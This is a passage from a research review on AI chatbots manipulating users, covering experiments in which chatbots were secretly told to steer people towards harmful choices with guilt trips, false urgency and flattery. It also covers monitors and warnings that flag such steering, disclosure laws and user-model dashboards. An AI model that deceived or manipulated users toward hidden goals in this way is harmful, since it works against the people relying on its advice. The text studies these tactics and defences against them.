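Following advice is harder to excuse when the promoted option is bad. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to make either financial or emotional decisions in three invented scenarios. The financial scenarios involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop, while the emotional ones involved low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a cheap product with a costly subscription or blaming oneself for the conflict.

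Participants rated the options, discussed them with a GPT-4o agent for about ten turns and rated them again. The researchers told a neutral agent to act in the participant's interest. They gave a manipulative agent a hidden target, with 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same target and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. All three agents also received the participant's scores on a personality test.

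| Decision and agent | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | Called the agent helpful | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
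| Emotional, manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, manipulative with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The first column includes people who moved from one harmful option to another. The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one), but the gap is large in both sets.

Most people called the manipulative agents helpful, even though those agents were working against them. The figures for ulterior motives understate suspicion, because Sabour and colleagues counted only the people who mentioned such motives unprompted when describing their overall impressions. Each group also had only about 39 people, so 8.1% is about three people.

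In financial decisions, people were about twice as likely to mention an ulterior motive when the agent had the list of tactics, but they switched to harmful options about as often with or without the list. Suspicion may not have protected them, or the tactics may have made some people suspicious and worked better on the rest, so that the two effects cancelled out. Sabour and colleagues did not report whether the suspicious participants chose differently from the others.

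They conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation in financial decisions than in emotional ones. The raw rates suggest this, but people who talked to the neutral agent also switched to harmful options more often in financial decisions. After subtracting the neutral group's rate, the manipulative agent's effect was about 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones. The effects were therefore similar, although people mentioned the manipulation less in the emotional scenarios, which are closer to what users discuss with companion chatbots.

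### Warnings that changed choices but not awareness

If people seldom notice manipulation on their own, a second system could point it out. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a monitor that reads a user's conversation with a chatbot. The monitor appears on screen as an animated dog that barks when it detects manipulation. They tested it on 150 Americans, who used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation about social media.

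At 10 of the 28 turns, the chatbot received a scripted instruction to do one of five things: flatter the participant, favour a brand, claim human experiences, slip in a topic the participant had not raised, or encourage something harmful, such as showing clients' names in the presentation. The participant then accepted or declined a suggestion, or chose between two named options. Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

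The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no monitor. Two groups read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation before they started, and one of these also wrote an example. The last two groups received warnings during the conversation, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer in writing.

| Condition | Followed the chatbot's steering | Flagged manipulative turns |
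|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning, can be dismissed | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning, written response required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Overall, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative turns. Only the warnings that people could dismiss reduced compliance significantly. The effect was clearest in a choice between two real hotels, where the chatbot promoted the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the people without a monitor chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who received dismissible warnings.

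The warnings did not increase recognition of manipulation on either of the study's measures. Flagging is a poor measure here, because people had little reason to flag a message that a warning had just pointed out. But when participants later rated how present manipulation had been, those who had received dismissible warnings gave no higher ratings than those who had received none (3.1 and 3.5 out of 7). Perhaps they did not believe the warnings, but the interruption made them look at the options again, so they resisted the manipulation without recognising it.

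Requiring a written response had no detectable benefit, although similar steps have reduced overreliance on AI in some other decisions. With 30 people per group, the true difference between the two kinds of warning could be anywhere from about 19 points in favour of the dismissible one to about 1 point in favour of the one requiring a response, so this doesn't prove that writing made the warnings worse.

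Participants flagged flattery only 4.0% of the time and followed the suggestions that came with it 77.0% of the time, the highest rate for any tactic. They flagged claims of human experience most often, at 14.0%, but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions. The chatbot was scripted to compliment the user's taste and then make a suggestion, and many people may simply have liked the suggestion. No group received the same suggestions without the compliments, so these figures don't show how much the tactics contributed.

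People who were better at recognising manipulation did not seem to be better at resisting it. Those who scored higher on a test of telling true news from false flagged slightly more manipulative turns (a correlation of 0.19) but were not significantly less likely to follow the chatbot (−0.07).

### Naming the tactic and the motive

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested warnings more detailed than a bark or a short prompt. They asked 488 Americans to choose a topic they were unsure about and rate how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged seven to ten messages with a Gemini model that was secretly pushing them towards a harmful conclusion. For example, it might steer someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

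After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag below it with the kind of pressure it used. Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might influence them and the hidden motive it might serve.

Participants without these annotations moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on average, while those with them moved 3.3 points. The difference is large, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 16 points. The annotations also reduced trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7. This supports the third premise of the argument for relying on users, that people who notice a problem trust the system less.

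The warning annotations reduced people's plans to act on the advice by 0.52 standard deviations, a smaller effect than the 0.84 drop in trust in the chatbot's intentions. Participants' confidence in their own answers rose by about 11 points whether or not they saw annotations, so the warnings did not make people less sure of the views they ended up with.

Even with the manipulation pointed out, 40.5% of participants' messages showed no resistance. Participants argued with the content of the advice in 28.4% of messages, as when one person wrote "Provide citations." They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. People who went along with the chatbot more often also shifted further towards the harmful belief, but this doesn't prove that arguing back protects anyone, since people who were harder to persuade may have argued more.

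The experiment has other limits. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so any one of them could have produced most of the effect. Participants who had just read that the chatbot was manipulating them may also have guessed that they weren't supposed to change their minds. And the researchers measured beliefs and intentions immediately after the conversation, not what people later did with their money.

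### When the warning is wrong

The tags in this experiment were unusually reliable because the manipulative chatbot itself recorded which tactic it was about to use before each reply, and the interface displayed this. An outside monitor would normally have only the text. Smith and colleagues had a language model classify 100 replies, and its labels agreed with those of two human annotators hardly better than chance (a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11). The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so it is often unclear which replies deserve a warning.

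The watchdog worked from the text and made many mistakes. In the group that could dismiss warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations and raised 4.1 alarms on the 18 other turns. About a third of its warnings therefore flagged turns where no manipulation was scripted. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the turns meant to be neutral, so most of these alarms were probably false.

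False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use if manipulation is rarer there than in the experiment. Suppose one turn in 100 is manipulative and the monitor is equally accurate. In 1,000 turns it would catch about 9 of the 10 manipulative ones and raise about 224 false alarms. Only one warning in 27 would be right, so users would have good reason to ignore the warnings.

People who took every warning seriously might reject good advice instead. The watchdog study measured compliance only where the chatbot was steering people, and every participant in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot. A warning that made people distrust everything would have looked successful in both. A better measure would be:

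selectivity = P(follows advice | honest) − P(follows advice | steered)

If a warning made users 18 percentage points less likely to follow manipulative advice and 18 points less likely to follow good advice, they would be safer from manipulation but no more selective. To measure selectivity, researchers would have to give some participants an honest chatbot and include some false alarms.

### How much noticing changes what people do

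The fourth premise is that people who trust a system less will act differently, and the evidence supports a weak version of it. The DISARM annotations reduced both trust and the intention to act, so the two can fall together. But the shoppers who noticed the steering were still influenced by it, and many of those who learned the whole truth kept their books. No study here isolated the effect of noticing. Werner and colleagues compared people who noticed with people who did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The other researchers randomly assigned warnings or labels, but besides helping people notice influence, a warning can interrupt them, explain a tactic or suggest the chatbot's goal.

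All five experiments also used chatbots that researchers had told to steer people. A chatbot that flatters because of its training has no secret target that a warning could reveal, and its influence may build up over months. The stakes were also low, since participants who chose the overpriced hotel did not have to stay there. People might be more careful with their own money, or more easily swayed by a chatbot they had trusted for a year.

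Noticing bias may not be enough, in part because people can know that advice is biased without knowing what unbiased advice would be. The participants choosing a hotel could see a named alternative and check its rating, and the warnings helped them a great deal. In the DISARM experiment, people who rejected the advice could fall back on their earlier beliefs. This is only a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by giving everyone the same warning and only some people a usable alternative.

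If it is right, flattery about other people will be especially hard to resist. Suppose the user suspects that the chatbot called her brother unreasonable only to please her. She can disregard its opinion, but she already thought he was unreasonable, so she may still send the cold reply. To do better, she needs to know what he meant, and the warning doesn't include that information.

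## What disclosure has to tell people

A notice can protect a user only if it contains something she doesn't already know. Suppose a regulator orders the travel company to warn customers about its chatbot. The company could give an identity disclosure, such as "You are chatting with an AI." It could give an intent disclosure, which states what the AI has been told to make the user believe or do, such as "We have instructed this chatbot to sell you our most expensive fares." Or it could give general instruction about AI, such as "Companies can instruct chatbots to persuade you, so their answers may be one-sided." This is true of chatbots in general, so it doesn't reveal anything specific about the company's own chatbot.

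Lawmakers have mostly required identity disclosure, which tells people they are talking to an AI. In a large experiment published in August 2026, it made practically no difference to how much a chatbot persuaded people, while intent disclosure, which tells people the chatbot is trying to persuade them, cut the effect in half. General instruction did about as well as intent disclosure in two experiments published in September.

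### Why the purpose of a message matters

The usual explanation is the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. People learn over their lives how and why others try to persuade them. Once they recognise a message as an attempt at persuasion, they use this knowledge to look for flaws, think of counterarguments and ask what the speaker stands to gain. A shopper who hears from a friend that a coat is very popular takes it as information, but she takes the same remark from a salesman on commission as a sales pitch.

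According to the model, a notice disclosing a message's purpose should make people scrutinise the message more, but only if they hadn't already worked out that purpose. For example, a sign saying that a salesman works for the shop would change nothing, because customers already know that.

### An AI label compared with a statement of purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared identity and intent disclosure. Each of 1,500 UK adults rated one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6-terra, to persuade people using facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. They chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in an earlier study, so that there would be a persuasive effect for the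 disclosures to reduce.

One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and an explanation that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with added text explaining that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", which position it would argue for, and that it had orders not to mention this. The card also quoted the main part of those orders. The chatbot was identical for everyone and had no information about which notice a participant had seen.

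| Notice | Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | Knew they had talked to an AI | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 98% | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 99% | 7.5% |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points | 99% | 15.5% |

An experiment can fail to find a difference simply because it is too small, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the label really did nothing. Before collecting data, they set limits of 3.7 points in either direction and decided to treat any smaller effect as practically zero. They then tested two hypotheses: that the label reduced persuasion by at least 3.7 points, and that it increased persuasion by at least 3.7 points. If the data reject both, only the small effects in between remain. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the label's effect lies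 inside the limits:

−3.7 < −1.97 and 2.08 < 3.7

The best estimate of the label's effect, after adjusting for people's starting attitudes and the policy they discussed, was 0.06 points. The 3.7-point limits were fairly generous, since a reduction that large would have removed 29% of the 12.6-point shift. But the interval is narrower, and it makes a reduction of more than about two points unlikely.

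The label failed because it told people what they already knew. Nearly everyone without a label realised they had been talking to an AI. Few participants overlooked the label, since 98% of those shown it remembered it. Even 30% of those shown no label falsely remembered one, perhaps because AI labels are now so common that people assume they must have seen one.

The intent disclosure gave people new information. Compared with those who saw only the label, participants who learned the chatbot's aim said they argued with it more in their heads, rated it as more manipulative and felt colder towards it, though they weren't significantly angrier. They didn't cut the conversation short, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. These results fit the persuasion knowledge model. But participants answered these questions after giving their final opinion of the policy, so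 their answers can't establish that arguing back protected them.

We also can't tell which part of the disclosure worked. It combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to hide the aim. The orders may have mattered a great deal, because they reveal bad faith as well as a purpose. A travel company that wrote "We earn more if you choose this fare" would reveal a motive but no concealment, and might have less effect. The e-book shoppers who saw "Sponsored" labels and a warning, for instance, chose only slightly fewer sponsored books than those who saw neither.

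### A general warning about AI

Each chatbot needs its own intent disclosure, written by somebody who knows its instructions. A general warning doesn't require that knowledge, so a school or a newspaper could give it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a general warning on Americans in two experiments. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The model usually argued against the participant's starting position.

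The warning was four sentences long. It told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they sometimes make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". It added that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present one side of an issue. (Strictly, the motives belong to whoever writes the prompt.)

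Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Orchinik and Rand got this figure by converting each result into a percentage before combining them. When they combined the results in points instead, warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The averages weight the studies and topics differently, so they needn't agree. Some of the 8.4-point shift may also come from people with extreme views drifting back towards the middle, which a warning wouldn't prevent. The warnings clearly helped, but the size of their effect is less certain than the interval suggests.

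In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for. The reduction was 3.5 points for this group and 3.2 for people given only the general warning, and the difference was not significant. Anyone could have worked out the model's side from its first few messages, so the extra sentence may have added little. It may be enough for people to know that a chatbot could have been told to persuade them. But Orchinik and Rand did not run an equivalence test on this comparison, and their data are consistent with a moderate difference in either direction.

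The warnings did not significantly reduce overall trust in generative AI. Average trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100, and given the confidence interval, a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. This is encouraging, because a warning that worked by making people distrust all AI would also lead them to reject a lot of good advice. But people could still trust AI in general while rejecting a particular correct answer, and the question about trust wouldn't detect that.

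### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of their first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* recommends reading that exception narrowly. It says the notice will help people make informed decisions and "calibrate their trust". It puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

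New York requires more frequent notices. Operators of AI companions must tell all users that they are not communicating with a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The three-hour rule will stay in force after another New York law, on chatbots and minors, takes effect in January 2027, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026).

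California considered a similar rule. An earlier version of its bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have required reminders every three hours for all users. The version that passed, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. It requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, and these must also suggest a break.

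A law signed in September 2026 will delete even that rule, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It will instead require that notices to children be "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", in language suited to a child. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). As written, California law will therefore require no repeated reminders for the first half of 2027.

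| Rule | Who must receive the notice | What it must convey | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Everyone, unless it is obvious | This is an AI | By the start of the first interaction |
| New York | All users of AI companions | This is not a human | At the start, then at least every three hours |
| California, all ages | Users who could reasonably be misled | This is not a human | No set time |
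| California, until the end of 2026 | Known minors | This is not a human; take a break | At least every three hours |
| California, from July 2027 | Children | This is an AI | Periodically in long interactions |

Operators don't have to disclose their goals in any of these notices. The travel company could comply with Article 50 by displaying "You are chatting with an AI" while its chatbot waited for customers to get tired. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's law on political advertising, which doesn't cover chatbots but requires advertisers to identify an advertisement as political, name its sponsor and explain how they used personal data to target it.

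Telling people that they are talking to an AI is still useful when they would otherwise think it was human, as they might on the telephone. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small experiment in which 22 adults talked with two chatbots and confided more in the one they had been told was human. People may therefore tell a supposed human things they would have kept from a machine. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr is evidence that disclosure won't make people more careful when they already know they are talking to an AI, but it is no argument against telling those who would otherwise be mistaken.

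### Whether repeated reminders help

New York's reminders have a different aim from a label on a political chatbot. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, argued for them in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He accepts that users know they are talking to an AI, but says they begin to treat it as a human and become attached to it. On his argument, a reminder can interrupt that process by drawing attention to something users know but aren't thinking about.

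Two public health and media researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, doubt this. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper from February 2026. They argue that reminders won't do much for people who deliberately sought out a chatbot, and could distress those who are already isolated. A banner saying that no human is listening may not help a lonely user who has described a bad day. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality, though that message alone can't show whether a reminder played any part.

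According to Michigan State University (2026), they also suggest that reminders could lead people to confide more in a chatbot and become more attached to it. But in the experiment with 22 adults, people confided less when they believed they were talking to a machine. Those people were meeting the chatbot for the first time, though, and someone who has talked to a companion chatbot for months, and has always known it is a machine, might react differently.

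Nobody seems to have tested the question directly by randomly assigning companion users to repeated reminders or none and tracking their attachment and mood. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide a little indirect evidence. In their study, an AI label that stayed on screen throughout the chat barely changed people's warmth towards the chatbot, which is not what Bores would predict. But the chats were short arguments about policy, so people had little chance to grow attached to the chatbot.

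The timing of the reminders also looks arbitrary. Someone who talks to a companion for forty minutes every evening will see New York's opening notice about 365 times a year and never reach the three-hour one. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the harm probably depends on the subject of the conversation, so a reminder might do less damage during small talk than when a user is describing her loneliness. Timed reminders don't take the subject into account. A system that did would have to infer how the user feels, and might get it wrong.

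### What a successful warning could cost

The political experiments included no honest chatbot, so they can't show whether people became more selective, and neither can the tests of warnings during a conversation. Most of the questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, and some participants may have resisted a good argument because a notice led them to expect a biased one.

This matters more for general warnings than for intent disclosures. If nine in ten of a chatbot's persuasive replies are sound, and a general warning halves the influence of every reply, the warning weakens nine sound replies for every unsound one. An intent disclosure appears only where an operator has told the system to persuade, so it doesn't affect other chatbots. But it can still hurt a good cause. Participants who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more willing to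 penalise the campaign, and a health department that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination could expect some of the same hostility.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of warnings may also weaken as people get used to them. Each participant in their study saw only one warning, before one conversation. Even without repeated exposure, a fifth of those who saw the intent disclosure could not correctly recall it at the end of the survey.

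A company can also write a misleading intent disclosure. The researchers quoted the chatbot's real instructions, but a company that wanted to exploit tired customers could write "Our assistant is here to help you find the right flight." Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and that auditors should be able to check them. Even an honest company can disclose only what it knows, and it may not know that its chatbot learned in training to flatter people.

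### A notice about fallible mind-reading

A chatbot can misread people even when its operator has no hidden purpose and only wants to give helpful answers. For example, it might tell a user that her brother is angry when he was only tired. If the operator truthfully disclosed its intent, she might trust that reading more.

An alternative to the AI label is a notice that the system can be wrong. ChatGPT has carried such a notice, and a post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute questions whether "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect people who treat a chatbot as though it had a mind. The results for the AI label give a further reason for doubt. Most users presumably know that chatbots make mistakes, so the notice may add as little as telling them that they are talking to an AI. They may not know how often chatbots misread people, or why.

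Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that her brother is angry or tired, and the chatbot says he is angry. If it is right about such messages with probability r, whichever of the two is true, her odds should change by this factor:

r / (1 − r)

If she assumes the AI is right 90% of the time, she multiplies her odds by 9 and becomes 90% sure that he is angry. If she learns from a notice that it is right only 60% of the time, she multiplies them by 1.5 and ends up 60% sure. The notice corrects her confidence, but she still can't tell whether this particular reading is wrong.

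No operator could honestly give a single accuracy figure, because accuracy varies with the kind of message, how much the user has explained and what counts as correct. A more practical notice would describe the evidence behind the interpretation. It might read, "This interpretation rests on one text message and your account of the quarrel. Your brother may have meant something else, and he is the best person to ask." Unlike a general warning about mistakes, this tells the user what information the chatbot lacked and where she could find it. The notice would also have to appear beside the interpretation, because a user who is upset probably won't think of a warning she read that morning.

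Such a notice would not excuse a badly worded reply. If the chatbot states flatly that her brother is trying to make her feel guilty, and a line underneath says it might be wrong, she has to decide which to believe. Yuan and colleagues found that hedged replies often still led to a single conclusion, and a standard notice could easily become another such hedge.

The law does not fill this gap. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them, but according to the European Commission they don't have to explain the system's purpose, and the article does not mention its accuracy. The Act's definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a chatbot that interprets typed words appears to fall outside the rule. California's new law comes a little closer by restricting a false claim of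 insight. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from claiming to understand a child because of a "special or unique relationship", but the law doesn't require anyone to explain how uncertain a chatbot's insight is.

No published experiment appears to have tested a notice written specifically about mistaken readings of people. The warning used by Orchinik and Rand mentioned honest mistakes alongside motives and manipulation, so its success can't be attributed to the mention of mistakes. A test would need to compare a specific notice with the familiar line about mistakes and with no notice, using some readings that the person described had confirmed and some that they had rejected. The researchers should also record how many users then contacted that person, because a notice that persuaded a user to ring her brother would have helped her even if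 it didn't change her opinion of the chatbot.

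## Designs that let people correct a system and reach their own judgment

If the travel chatbot has concluded that its user is angry, even a well-written warning that it may be wrong does not let her change that conclusion. To think independently, she has to be able to find out what the chatbot inferred, reject it, consider other explanations and decide what to do for her own reasons. She can do this and still agree with the chatbot. Someone thinks for herself if she compares a chatbot's reading of her brother with what she knows and then accepts it, but not if she automatically rejects everything it says.

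### A dashboard for the chatbot's inferences

A user model is what a system has inferred about the person it is talking to. Some systems store it as text, but it can also exist only in a language model's internal activity. Asking the chatbot about it is unreliable, because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, therefore read the user model from the inside. Their prototype, TalkTuner, ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and covered the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They built it in four steps:

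1. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imagined user had a known trait, such as being over 64.
2. After the user's last message they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or the relevant trait) and recorded the model's internal activity at that point, a list of 5,120 numbers.
3. For each category they trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give each number.
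4. During a live chat, the probes scored the model's activity after each message, and a panel beside the chat displayed the results.

A probe's score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀

The x values are the activity and the w values are the learned weights. A total of 0 gives a score of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on artificial conversations not used in training.

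The user sees each trait start as "unknown" and then change to the likeliest category, with a percentage for confidence. If it is wrong, she can pin the trait by clicking an arrow that sets a category to 100% or 0%. The program then pushes the model's activity in the direction associated with that category, and the chatbot writes its reply again:

new activity = old activity + N × v

Here v is the direction, which comes from a second set of probes, and N is the strength of the push. Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 questions for each trait, and GPT-4 could tell which reply belonged to which setting in 93% to 100% of cases. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

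Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, then used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the panel matched their own descriptions of their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often about men (70%) than about women (59%). One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The panel showed that the chatbot had wrongly classified him as a woman, which was useful to him because it explained the suggestions.

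Pinning also exposed biases that the researchers had not expected. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives but got only eight days after he set his status towards low. Three participants got more detailed answers when they pinned their gender to male. Another woman, who also got better answers this way, said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". Five people were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred, but participants still strongly wanted to see it (6.1 out of 7 on average).

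The study gives good evidence that people can use such a panel to find and change an inference, but it did not measure whether they made better decisions. Inferences about emotions would be harder to correct than inferences about age, which every participant already knew. People sometimes defer to a machine's reading of their feelings, so a panel that showed "angry: 71%" might persuade the tired traveller that she was angry. Training the probes would also be difficult. Researchers can script an imagined user who is over 64, but only a real person can report whether she was tired when she typed "Fine, do what you want", and she may not be sure. Having a separate probe for each category would work well for emotions, because the scores need not add up to 100% and a panel could show that she was both tired and cross.

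No published dashboard appears to show users a chatbot's internal estimate of their emotions or intentions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, still described such dashboards as a recent idea that might help users spot errors. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a dashboard to show the chatbot's personality instead of the user's traits. Participants designed a chatbot by writing instructions for it, and those who saw the dashboard wrote about as many versions as those who did not (1.64 and 1.58 on average), although their revisions may have been better.

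Researchers have made more progress with intentions that the system writes down. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant for people exploring data on a screen. Before it offers help, SpotMe must write a short description of what the user appears to be trying to do. At one of its settings, it then prompts her to accept or decline the help. A designer could show her the description, which would be easier to understand than a probe's score, and let her rewrite it. But her correction would matter only if the system's behaviour depended on the written description. Otherwise, the underlying model could continue to respond as if she were angry after she had deleted "angry" from the description.

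### People who do not want to be read

In a study by Wang and colleagues, practitioners repaired invented cases of AI systems misreading people, often by having the system ask before acting. Three pairs changed a trip planner to suggest new dates or itineraries instead of booking them. One pair gave a cooking robot a chime that meant "do you want me to act or not?" Another had a family assistant wait until a mother had calmed down about her broken china before asking how things were going.

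Wang and colleagues recommend a continuing loop in which the system interprets a cue, makes a small adjustment, observes how the user responds and revises its later behaviour. For example, a phone might detect that its owner is shaking it and switching rapidly between tasks, ask whether she needs help, and learn from her answer. This keeps early mistakes small, but the system also has to interpret her response. If she ignores the offer, she may not need help or may be too annoyed to reply. A system that learns from whatever pleases her could also become sycophantic.

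Some people would rather a system did not try to infer what they think or feel. To read people better, the practitioners' designs drew on cameras, heart rates, private messages and medical records. One practitioner asked, "do the people want to be seen?" Another expected that people would eventually opt out, because nobody wants to feel they are living on film. A third noticed that her own design gave users no way to tell the AI to stop. Two pairs designed a home assistant that switched itself off when it detected that its owner wanted to be alone, but it would have to keep watching her to detect this. An ordinary off switch requires no inference and works even when the system has misread her.

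These designs were storyboards, and Wang and colleagues had told the practitioners to ignore practical constraints while drawing them. When they were asked afterwards about their own jobs, some doubted that companies would build such designs. One said it was much easier to sell a phone with a better camera and a longer battery life.

### Reflection during distress

A user who can correct a system still has to feel able to question it. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue that this is especially hard for people in severe distress. They cite research suggesting that distress makes it harder to process new information and easier to jump to conclusions, and that people in acute distress more readily treat what an apparent authority tells them as instructions. Many people also start using a chatbot for something else and only later turn to it for support. In one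 interview study, no participant had first used a chatbot for mental health, and several had started with programming.

Pendse and colleagues propose "reflective interpretability", which has three parts. Users should be able to make sense of how the chatbot produced a reply. They should know the fixed limits of its support and what would trigger them. And the interface should encourage them to interpret replies in ways that serve their long-term well-being, instead of taking them as orders. One way to begin is role induction, in which therapists explain at the outset how they work, what they can't offer, when confidentiality ends and what a client can do if the support isn't helping.

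Pendse and colleagues do not simply recommend more explanation, because extra detail can make a reply look more authoritative and leave users less vigilant, much as the coloured words did for people whom the E-meter had misread. They also cite a review that found fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI tested whether people could understand the explanations.

The proposal asks people to reflect when they are least able to. Role induction partly avoids this problem if it comes early, before a user who arrived for help with code starts describing a crisis. Pendse and colleagues also borrow the idea of a psychiatric advance directive, an instruction that someone writes while well about how others should treat them when they are unwell. They argue from clinical research and ethics, and have not tested whether such a chatbot would help anyone.

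### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people stop and think, or commit to their own answer, before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to catch hasty judgments. Results there have been mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which training in cognitive errors and how to counter them improved mental health professionals' diagnoses of bipolar disorder in children. In another study it describes, training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

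Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right three times in four. When it was wrong, it had missed the starchiest item on the plate, so a careful person could see the mistake. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. The others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

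| Condition | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Wrong advice cut accuracy by 41 points when people saw it immediately, and the forcing designs reduced that loss by 19 points. People would still have done much better on those questions without the AI. Forcing did not significantly change overall accuracy, and the AI was right on three quarters of the questions. A rough calculation from these figures implies that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing (about 67% correct, compared with 72%). The difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing may also make people benefit less from good advice.

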